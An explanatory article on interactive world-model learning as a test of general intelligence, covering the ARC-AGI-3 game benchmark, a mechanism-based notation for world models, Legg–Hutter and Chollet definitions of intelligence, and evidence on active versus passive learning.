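# Interactive world-model learning as a test of general intelligence

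## What an unfamiliar environment is, and what a world model of it contains

In interactive world-model learning, an agent enters an unfamiliar environment, learns how the environment behaves by acting in it, and uses what it learns to choose its next actions. Children do this with a new toy, and adults do it within minutes of starting a new video game. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science see it as a central part of general intelligence and test it by having people and AI systems play the same unfamiliar games.

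ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games released in March 2026. According to the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. AutumnBench, which Archana Warrier and colleagues published in 2026, also places a learner in an unfamiliar environment, but it separates gathering information from the later tasks that use it. Its environments can include hidden states and random outcomes.

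Most of the AI systems that take these tests are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. During 2026 the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% at launch to the 100% that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model reached 100% only in a harness that carries its reasoning over from move to move.

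### Agents, states and observations

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, whether a person at a keyboard or a language model. The state is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next. An observation is what the agent gets to see of the state, an action is an input that can change it, and a transition is the step from one state to the next. With $x_t$ for the state at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, the environment computes

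$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, a_t)$$

and then shows the agent an observation of $x_{t+1}$. In ARC-AGI-3 the function $F$ is deterministic, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Where chance plays a part, $F$ gives probabilities for several possible next states.

An observation in ARC-AGI-3 is a frame, which is a 64×64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Sometimes a few frames arrive together to show an animation. Each game accepts some subset of these inputs: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The player can also reset. Nothing moves between turns, so an agent can think for as long as it likes. The Foundation counts an input as an action only if it affects the environment, which excludes reasoning steps and calls to outside tools.

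The state is partly hidden when the observation leaves out something that affects what follows, so two moments can look the same and continue differently. The software that the Foundation uses to check its games maps each level as a graph, in which every node is a state and every edge an action. It builds each node from both the frame and the hidden state. In its map of the first level of a game named LS20, the same structure appears three times because the player has three lives. The same layout is a different state with one life left than with three, since the next mistake has a different result. A player can read the number of lives from the frame if a counter on the screen shows it, but has to rely on memory of earlier turns for any variable that leaves no trace on the screen.

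The agent has to interpret even the visible part of the state. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, point out that it receives a grid of colour numbers and a set of legal actions, with no list of objects. They divide the agent's problem into "state grounding", which is deciding which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties to track, and "mechanism discovery", which is finding out how actions change those properties. A rule such as "the player moves left" depends on first deciding which cells are the player.

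### Static tasks and interactive environments

In a static task, the solver has all its evidence at the start. ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of such tasks. Each task shows a handful of pairs of input and output grids, with up to 30×30 cells per grid in ten colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns every input into its output and apply it to a new input. People take about 30 seconds per task on average. A solver who is stuck can keep studying the examples but can't get more of them.

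An ARC-AGI-3 game opens with a picture of the starting position and no examples. In its launch-test prompt, the Foundation told each model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win, but not what counted as winning. Everything the player learns after that depends on its actions. An input–output pair in ARC-AGI-1 is rather like one transition that somebody else chose to record, whereas an agent in an interactive environment has to produce its own transitions. Some actions produce much more informative transitions than others.

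Acting also changes the environment being studied. A player who removes an object to see what happens may have removed the only one, and can get it back only by using undo, if the game offers it, or by restarting the level. Someone solving a static puzzle can look again at a pair of grids they misread, and they know that success means filling in a grid correctly. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to do goal inference, which means working out what counts as success without being told.

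Both formats require the player to infer a rule from little data, and *ARC-AGI-3* lists this "modeling" as a demand that the new benchmark inherits from the earlier ones. The interactive format also requires the player to explore (act to gain information), choose a goal, and plan and execute a path towards it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones add new rules or combine old ones in new ways, so a player who has understood the first level can use that knowledge in later ones.

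### A world model as a list of mechanisms

A world model is an agent's internal representation of how an environment works, good enough to predict the results of actions the agent has not yet taken. This definition doesn't specify the model's form. A person's model may be a few expectations, only partly put into words. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, kept notes in its own shorthand. ARC Prize reproduces an entry that begins "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)", which pairs each operation with the screen position to click to perform it. Zeng and colleagues have their AI models write the rules as a program, which the agent can run to predict the next state.

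An agent needs rules that each depend on a few features and hold across all the frames that share them, because it cannot store an answer for every possible frame in a table. A grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colours has $16^{4096}$ possible frames, a number with more than 4,900 digits, and an agent will see a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, give a notation for such rules. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3. To describe what the players understood, they break a world model $W$ down into separate rules, $m_1$ to $m_K$, which they call mechanisms. Every such rule has the form

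$$m:\quad C_m(x_t, a_t) = 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; x_{t+1}[V_m] = E_m(x_t, a_t).$$

The condition $C_m$ equals 1 when the mechanism applies and 0 otherwise. $V_m$ is the set of variables the mechanism affects, and the function $E_m$ gives their new values. Each mechanism covers only the variables in its $V_m$, and several mechanisms together make up a transition.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with four rules from a game named BP35. (The games have four-character names so that the name gives nothing away.) Set out in the notation, they look like this:

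| Mechanism | Condition | Variable affected | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | Player presses left; cell to the left is clear | Player's horizontal position | One cell further left |
| Blocked step | Player presses left; solid block to the left | Player's horizontal position | Same as before |
| Upward pull | Gravity points up; cell above is clear | Player's vertical position | Higher up |
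| Support removal | Player clicks a green support | That support | Gone |

Liu and colleagues list a mechanism separately whenever it can by itself change what a player predicts, chooses or regards as risky. The blocked step qualifies even though it changes nothing, because it lets the player predict when pressing left will waste a move. The upward pull's condition includes no key or click, so the pull can apply whatever the player does and can combine with any of the other rules. If the player steps left into a column with open space overhead, the step and the pull both apply, and the figure ends up to the left and higher. A newcomer could easily conclude that the left key moves things diagonally.

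These four rules are a sample of the 354 mechanisms that Liu and colleagues catalogued across the 25 public games, about 14 per game. Players need 320 of them to finish the games. Their definition of a world model also includes the goal, and a winning condition has the same form as any other rule. In the maze-like game TU93, for instance, the condition is that the player stands on the green endpoint, and the effect is that the level ends.

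A child could understand the rules of BP35 once they are written out. But in the Foundation's tests around the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on the game, both on its own and inside a harness that had raised its score on another game to 97.1%.

### What three moves reveal

In an invented layout that obeys BP35's rules, gravity points up and the player's figure rests against a solid ceiling. One cell to the figure's left, the ceiling is a green support. A solid block is two cells to the figure's left, at the same height as the figure. The player sees only coloured squares and doesn't know any of these terms.

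The player presses left, and one small shape moves one cell to the left. The player probably controls that shape, but the observation fits several rules equally well: the left key moves the shape left, any key moves it left, or it drifts left every turn whatever the player presses.

The player presses left again and nothing changes. This rules out steady drift and the idea that the left key always moves the shape. The remaining explanations are that the block stopped the shape, that the key works only once, or that the shape has reached the edge of the area it can move in. Pressing left somewhere else, away from any block, would help distinguish between them.

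Now the player clicks the green square overhead. It disappears and the shape rises. Two mechanisms have applied here, because the click removed the support and the upward pull then moved the shape into the empty space. A player could easily conclude instead that clicking green lifts the shape, which fits everything so far but is wrong. The two explanations predict different results for moves the player has not yet made. If clicking green lifted the shape, clicking a green support at the far side of the screen would lift it too. In fact, that support would vanish and the shape would stay put. The correct explanation also predicts that the shape will rise without a click as soon as it moves under an open column.

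After three moves, the player can guess from symmetry that the right key probably mirrors the left one. Thinking harder about the same moves will not confirm that guess, or reveal whether gravity can ever point another way, how far the pull will carry the shape, whether squares of other colours respond to clicks, or what ends the level.

Liu and colleagues treat one round of this process as a function, which takes in the current model $W_t$ and the history $H_t$ of observations, actions and outcomes so far:

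$$\text{Think}(W_t, H_t) = (a_t, W_{t+1}).$$

Each round of thinking produces both the next action and a revised model, and the action's result informs the next round. One BP35 player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games and tried to interact with it. The player had borrowed a complete mechanism from Mario, with a condition and an effect, and dropped it when the object did not behave like a pipe.

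A world model can be useful before it is complete. A player of the game TU93 described an enemy as following the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without having worked out the delay in its movement. An omission matters more when it concerns how two rules combine. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines the game CD82, in which Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and had seen by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined these rules into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce the target pattern, and it scored 0%. The effect of pouring depends on the container's orientation, a variable that Claude's account of pouring seems to have left out.

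### What a world model is not

A memorised action sequence can win a game without a world model. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people had made. The replay works every time because the games are deterministic. The program makes no predictions, and it would keep sending the same inputs if someone moved a single block.

Luck can have the same effect within a single level. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game named KA59 in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported the active character. That level was easy enough to finish despite the mistake, but the next one required the player to match shapes and push them, and the run never recovered.

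A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent has seen. Every agent has one, and it may or may not involve predicting what each action would lead to. The rule "If the left key does nothing, click the nearest green square" might get a player through several levels of BP35, but it doesn't predict what the click will do, so it can't help the player decide whether to click a support on the far side of the screen. An agent with a world model can predict where a plan would lead before making a move.

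These cases can look alike from the outside. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly pushes an object and may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or clinging to a mistaken belief. To judge whether a player has recognised a mechanism, they therefore look for a correct statement of the rule, or for a deliberate prediction, test or plan whose outcome rules out the remaining explanations. They do not accept a completed level, or an effect set off by accident, as evidence.

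The term "world model" also refers to neural networks that generate video. A video generator draws on its training footage to produce frames that look like a plausible continuation of earlier ones. Many such systems do not take actions as input, so they cannot predict what would happen if the player clicked the support instead of pressing left. A plausible continuation can also be wrong. In the BP35 layout above, a clip in which the figure falls after losing its support would look natural but be incorrect. A generator that accepted actions and correctly predicted the results of untried ones in an unfamiliar game would have a world model in this field's sense, even if it stored nothing like a list of rules.

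## Definitions of intelligence that call for an interactive test

Working out the rules of BP35 is one skill among many, so treating it as a test of general intelligence requires a definition of intelligence that makes this kind of learning central. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as success across all possible environments. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as efficiency in learning new skills, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks follow that definition.

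### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists and condensed what they had in common: intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version the agent acts, and the environment replies with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good the agent's situation is. Nobody tells the agent what earns reward, so it has to find out by acting. Its intelligence is

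$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Program length depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter assume one idealised computer, the reference machine, that runs all the programs.

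The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

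Suppose $E$ held only two environments. In the simple one, whose shortest program has 3 bits, the same key always earns reward. In the harder one, at 5 bits, the rewarding key changes in a pattern. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A is good at the simple environment and agent B at the harder one:

| | Reward in simple environment (weight 1/8) | Reward in harder environment (weight 1/32) | $\Upsilon$ |
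|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.106 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 |

Agent A ranks higher because reward in the simple environment counts four times as much, even though A's unweighted average is 0.5 and B's is 0.75.

A different reference machine could have a built-in instruction for the changing pattern and only a roundabout way to describe a constant one. The two program lengths could then swap. If they did, agent A would score 0.050 and agent B 0.141, with no change in what either agent can do. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could depend on the machine, but expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

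The dependence can be extreme. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine puts the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If the reference machine gives that environment nearly all the weight, following the policy is nearly the best an agent can do. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the machine be easy to translate into a trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

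Even with a sensible machine, the weighting is disputable. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

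The formula also cannot be computed, because no program can find $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that $E$ can be a smaller set and discusses applying the measure to games. A benchmark of games is in effect a small $E$ with weights chosen by its designers. ARC-AGI-3 averages over its games, so the dispute about weights becomes a dispute about which games to include.

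Legg and Hutter wanted tests in which the agent acts. They criticised an earlier test, which used letter sequences graded by complexity, because its problems were passive. They wrote that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its success across environments, regardless of how it came by its ability. They would count an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Chollet thinks the origin of the ability matters most, because developers can produce skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat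 it within days.

Chollet therefore measures a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency". With the symbols slightly simplified, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}_{T,C}}{\text{priors}_T + \text{experience}_{T,C}}\right].$$

The average is taken over the tasks $T in a chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as having learned the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on reaching it. Each $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. Courses that fall short of it add nothing, so a system that learns only some of the time gets a lower score.

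The fraction divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. Priors are the share of the shortest solution's information that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Suppose two systems start with 0.4 of the solution and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.3. One learns from the evidence the first time it sees it, so its experience is 0.2 and its fraction is 0.3/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.5. The other needs to see the same evidence three times, so its experience is 0.6 and its fraction is 0.3/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.3.

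Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution differs from the simplest program that performs perfectly in training, after allowing for what the system already knew. In Chollet's example, points on a line are labelled "true" or "false". A learner that sees false at −0.75 and true at 0.15 could adopt the short rule "true above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is true, that rule fails, while a longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. Legg and Hutter reward agents for preferring simple explanations, but Chollet warns that the shortest explanation of the past can leave out what a learner needs later.

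Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one, so human intelligence is specialised. Chollet proposes comparing AI systems with people on tasks that people can learn, with both starting from similar prior knowledge.

This definition has the same computability problem, because Chollet measures all three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Priors are especially awkward to measure. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test like this should not compare people with AI systems whose prior knowledge is more extensive than the test assumes. Frontier language models seem to be such systems, because they are trained on much of what people have written. A defender can answer that only knowledge relevant to the task counts as a prior, and that most of what the models learned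 in training is irrelevant to a truly unfamiliar game. The fairness of the comparison then depends on how unfamiliar the games are.

### ARC Prize's four components

*ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It divides an agent's intelligence into four components: exploration, modelling (building a world model), goal-setting (identifying desirable future states without instructions), and planning and execution (including correcting course).

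In the BP35 layout, a player explores by clicking the green square to see what happens. The player models the game by concluding that the square had been holding the figure in place, and sets a goal by deciding that some spot on the screen is worth reaching. The player then plans a series of steps and clicks, and revises the plan if the figure stops somewhere unexpected.

The player also needs memory to use what it learned from the click when it makes a plan, perhaps three levels later. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't list memory as a component, but earlier accounts of the benchmark did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) listed on-the-fly learning, exploration, memory and goal acquisition. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, listed exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. Chollet's formula doesn't single out any of these components, and the changes between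 lists suggest that ARC Prize picked them by judgement.

### From the definition to the test

The case for interactive testing is spread over several of these works. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills.

Defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency is a choice, and Chollet defends it as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system can surpass an educated adult on tasks that need much knowledge and still do very badly on novel reasoning. No test result can settle whether to call such a system intelligent, because that depends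 on the definition.

Legg and Hutter object to making computational efficiency part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does, however, give higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions and ignores computation, so on this point it is compatible with both definitions.

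2. General intelligence is this efficiency across the whole range of skills that people can learn.

No benchmark covers that range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude at those puzzles. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly asks whether the success of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1 was evidence of intelligence or of a benchmark poorly suited to measuring it, and proposes a different definition and benchmark.

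According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet says "general" means being able to face any new task and solve it independently. He was answering another complaint, that models scored badly at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 only because they had a basic prompt and no special harness. Ordinary people can solve these games without help, so a general system should too. If this is right, a system that fails is not yet general. Success wouldn't prove that a system is general, since it may be good at small grid games and poor at learning other things. In 2019 Chollet called the hope that a solver of the original ARC tasks would be widely useful "highly speculative" and compared it to the hopes researchers once had for chess.

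3. Learning of this kind takes exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, with memory to connect them.

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of many capacities, with no fixed set that an agent must have. Their account fits people who forget quickly but may still reason well about a problem in front of them, and people who rarely start anything on their own but solve whatever they are given. It would be odd to call either group unintelligent. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, and an agent with slightly more memory can exploit this. In another, an agent has to give up a small reward at the foot of a playground slide to earn a larger one by climbing it, so an agent that looks two steps ahead does better. Memory and planning raise an agent's score in such environments, but an agent without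 them can still do well elsewhere.

Goal-setting has the weakest support of the four components. Legg and Hutter give the agent a reward signal. Chollet's formal setup includes a scoring function and feedback, and assumes that the system tries to do well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. Legg and Hutter remark that intelligence would be unobservable in an agent with no goal, but it can be observed in an agent that pursues only the goals it is given.

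The games also do not fully test this component. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that decides what to aim for from cues in the environment and its "own intrinsic drive", but the games' designers have fixed the winning condition. A player who invented a different aim, however skilfully they pursued it, would not finish the level. The games therefore test whether a player can infer a goal, which is easier to justify as part of learning a new task than having goals of one's own.

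4. A static task supplies the evidence and the goal, so it cannot measure exploration or goal inference, or how much evidence the solver would have needed.

Static tests can measure learning indirectly, because someone who learns well will usually have learned a lot. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests give stable results and predict academic performance. A static test can still underrate a person with little schooling. Inferring learning ability from a test score is much riskier for machines, since a collection of special-purpose programs for number series and shape puzzles might get a respectable IQ score and be useless at anything else. This is a reason to use unfamiliar tasks, which can be static or interactive.

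A better reason for interaction is that it can measure how much evidence a solver needs. Every solver of an ARC-AGI-1 task sees the same few examples, so the test cannot measure how many examples each solver needs. In 2019, Chollet suggested letting the solver ask for new inputs, propose answers and get feedback until it is reliably right, then scoring it by how much feedback it needed. He called this a more direct measure of intelligence as the formula defines it.

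That proposal would measure efficiency without a changing world to explore or a hidden goal to infer. The definition of intelligence as efficiency therefore supports a test in which the solver can ask for more evidence. To get from there to a game without instructions, one also has to accept that exploration and goal inference belong to general intelligence. (Whether an agent could learn just as much by watching is a separate question.)

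5. Therefore, a test of general intelligence must be interactive.

An ability can be part of general intelligence without being necessary for it. If exploration is such an ability, a set of tests that never measures it is incomplete, and an interactive test would fill the gap. Other tests of general intelligence could still be non-interactive, and an agent that explores badly could still have general intelligence. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness supports this. A fitness test would have people run, swim and do sit-ups, and a fit swimmer who runs badly would lose marks for running. An ARC-AGI-3 level, by contrast, requires several abilities at once, so a player who plans well but misreads the goal may never finish the level, and the score will not show that the planning was good.

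An interactive format does not guarantee that a game measures these abilities either. In ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition, the winning agent, StochasticGoose, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and otherwise acted largely at random. It completed 18 levels and took 255,964 actions, but scored only 12.58% because the scoring compared its action count with the number people needed. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search.

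## Whether a world model can be learned without acting

A person who watches someone else play the game BP35 sees every frame the player sees but presses no keys. If the watcher learns the game just as well, the case for interactive tests is weaker. Acting might be necessary to learn a world model, to use one, or to show that an agent has one. People often treat these three claims as one, although the evidence for each is different.

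### What observation leaves open

A lamp and a bell in a room are both on in half of all minutes and both off in the rest. An observer who can't touch them records their states for 1,000 minutes. The record contains about 500 minutes with both on, about 500 with both off, and none with only one on.

At least three causal structures fit this record. The lamp may set off the bell, the bell may switch on the lamp, or a hidden timer may control both. All three give any particular sequence of 1,000 minutes the same probability, $(1/2)^{1000}$, so an observer can't tell which is correct from this record or from another 1,000 minutes of watching.

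Suppose the observer may now touch the lamp. They wait for a minute when both are off and force the lamp on. If the lamp controls the bell, the bell rings, and otherwise it stays silent. One press has settled whether the lamp controls the bell. If the bell stays silent, the observer can force the bell on in another quiet minute, and the lamp will light up only if the bell controls it. For presses at random minutes, the probabilities are:

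| Structure | Bell is on when the observer sees the lamp on | Bell is on when the observer forces the lamp on | Lamp is on when the observer forces the bell on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp sets off bell | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bell switches on lamp | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Timer controls both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first kind of probability as $P(\text{bell} \mid \text{lamp})$ and the second as $P(\text{bell} \mid do(\text{lamp}))$, where $do$ marks a value that somebody has set from outside. Observed probabilities usually fit several causal structures, which imply different effects for the same intervention. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that observation alone identifies the structure in a few cases but is generally not enough. Extra assumptions, such as that causes precede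 their effects, can narrow the options. If the lamp always came on a second before the bell, the observer could rule out the bell as the cause, but a timer might still be triggering both.

The same gap affects AI systems that learn from video. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a model that learns from clips of actions others chose, then takes a scene and an action and generates a video of what follows. Its predictions match the effects of the agent's own actions only under certain conditions, which the paper assumes. The predictions can be wrong when the people in the clips had reasons for acting that the camera didn't record. For example, drivers might brake hard mostly when they notice a danger outside the frame. A model that learned from such clips could associate braking with collisions, and a planner using it might avoid braking.

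This problem is smaller in ARC-AGI-3. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the player's reasons for pressing a key don't affect the result. A watcher who can see the key presses and the relevant part of the state can treat each press as an experiment, but can't choose which experiments are run. In the BP35 layout, a watcher who wonders whether clicking green lifts the figure needs to see a click on a support at the far side of the screen, and the player may never make one.

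### Active and passive learners with the same data

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether young animals can learn from sights that another animal's movements produce. They reared kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism transferred its movements to the other, which was kept from walking but received equivalent visual stimulation.

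Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the active kittens told the two sides apart, while the passive ones showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

Held's team tested whether passive transport had taught the kittens not to move in response to what they saw. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while the apparatus carried them. The same kitten later passed the visual cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so a general reluctance to move cannot explain the failure.

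Learning to perceive depth might require attention rather than walking. Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result, and one team suspected that the passive kittens were not looking. It gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups could discriminate depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention could not. Bermejo and colleagues distinguish between action that helps learning, action that is causally necessary for it, and action that is part of the learning itself. The toy-car result suggests that walking only helps learning.

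It is also unclear what the passive kittens lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that they may have had the same visual experiences as the active ones without learning how to connect those experiences to movements, in which case they could see the drop but did not know how to respond to it. Even if the original interpretation is right, the experiment is weak evidence about how an adult works out a puzzle game, because that is very different from a kitten developing its sight.

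Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a software version of the carousel experiment with pairs of agents. One agent in each pair learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The other learned from the same data in the same order but never chose a move during training. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for their partners. On average, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of the situations the active agent met.

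Ostrovski and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of data on moves that the active agent rarely makes. Both networks have to estimate how good those moves are. If the active agent's estimate is too high, it tries the move, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. The passive agent can keep the same error indefinitely. In all but the easiest games, even a passive agent that started as an exact copy of a trained agent quickly got worse when it learned only from the original's play. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent did better relative to it.

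These agents learned the value of each move rather than a model that predicts the next frame, so the experiment shows how hard it is to learn to act from someone else's data. A world model would probably have a similar problem, since it too would have little information about moves that are rare in the data.

### Learning from other people's experiments

The case for passive learning is strongest when the data include experiments. The lamp-and-bell record contains no interventions, but much of what people write and film does. A repair log, for example, lists what the mechanic changed and whether the machine then worked. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results are still experimental when someone only reads about them, and they apply the same reasoning to language models that learn from the internet. On this view, Pearl's barrier still applies to purely observational data,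 but a language model's training text also includes records of interventions.

They also argue that a passive learner can pick up a strategy for experimenting. Suppose an expert always sets each variable in turn, notes what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner that imitates the expert can repeat the experiments on a system it has never seen, because they follow a fixed routine. The results give it all the information it needs to work out the causal structure, so it can in principle reach the goal.

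To test the idea, Lampinen and colleagues built systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influence others. Each episode used a new system. The agent had five steps to set variables and see the effects, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible. During training it only imitated recorded expert play. D never affected E in the training systems, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the main path to it.

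The agent came close to the best possible reward on these test systems. Simpler strategies might have earned some of that reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's strategy much better than any of the four. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, the agent learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

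The other experiments were closer to a game. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features counted, and the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in that feature. It could find out which feature counted by transforming objects with a magic wand and picking them up. Agents that learned by imitation could do this with new objects, and they learned it more easily if they also had to predict written explanations of the results during training. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. Its prompt included four worked examples, in which only two of the three features counted. Chinchilla could generalise to the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

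The results depend on training data that showed an expert experimenting, systems with few variables and no feedback loops, and a small number of possible experiments. The agent also had to intervene during the test, and a follow-up experiment found that watching was not enough. It learned its general strategy from recordings but built its model of each new system from its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents with some active training will generally develop more robust strategies.

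Passive learning can also teach a model much about how things move. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) describes a model that learns mostly from recordings that don't label the actions taken, by inferring those actions. On simulated control tasks, it did well with about a tenth as many labelled examples as models that rely on labels alone. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) removes the labels altogether. One network learns from video what a successful attempt looks like, and the agent learns which of its own actions produce each change by trying to follow the resulting plans. Someone who watched BP35 without seeing the keyboard could learn that supports vanish and the figure rises, but would still need to press a few keys to find out what they do.

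Players of ARC-AGI-3 also get some of their knowledge from outside the game. Liu and colleagues compared when each mechanism first took effect with when the player first recognised it. People recognised 57 of 1,425 mechanism instances (4.0%) before triggering them. For five AI configurations, the figure ranged from 7.3% to 11.3%. In TU93, one person guessed that the green endpoint was the goal and headed for it. Both people and AI configurations recognised the great majority of mechanisms only after triggering them.

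A learner therefore doesn't have to carry out every experiment itself. It could get a world model of a level without acting if it had a complete map of the level's states and transitions, such as the ones ARC Prize's checking software produces. But a person or program must first try the actions to produce that record. When an environment is new to everyone, no such record exists, so the learner has to act or have someone else act for it.

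### Three positions on how AI systems should learn

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful human data. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can go far beyond them, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing data. They propose that agents learn mostly from their own experience, in a stream that lasts for years. These agents would act through more than conversation, and their rewards would come from measured results, such as exam scores for a tutoring system, rather than a person's opinion of the answer. An agent could plan using a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, and would correct the model whenever a prediction failed.

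Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, as one of their main examples. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In their thought experiment, an agent that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

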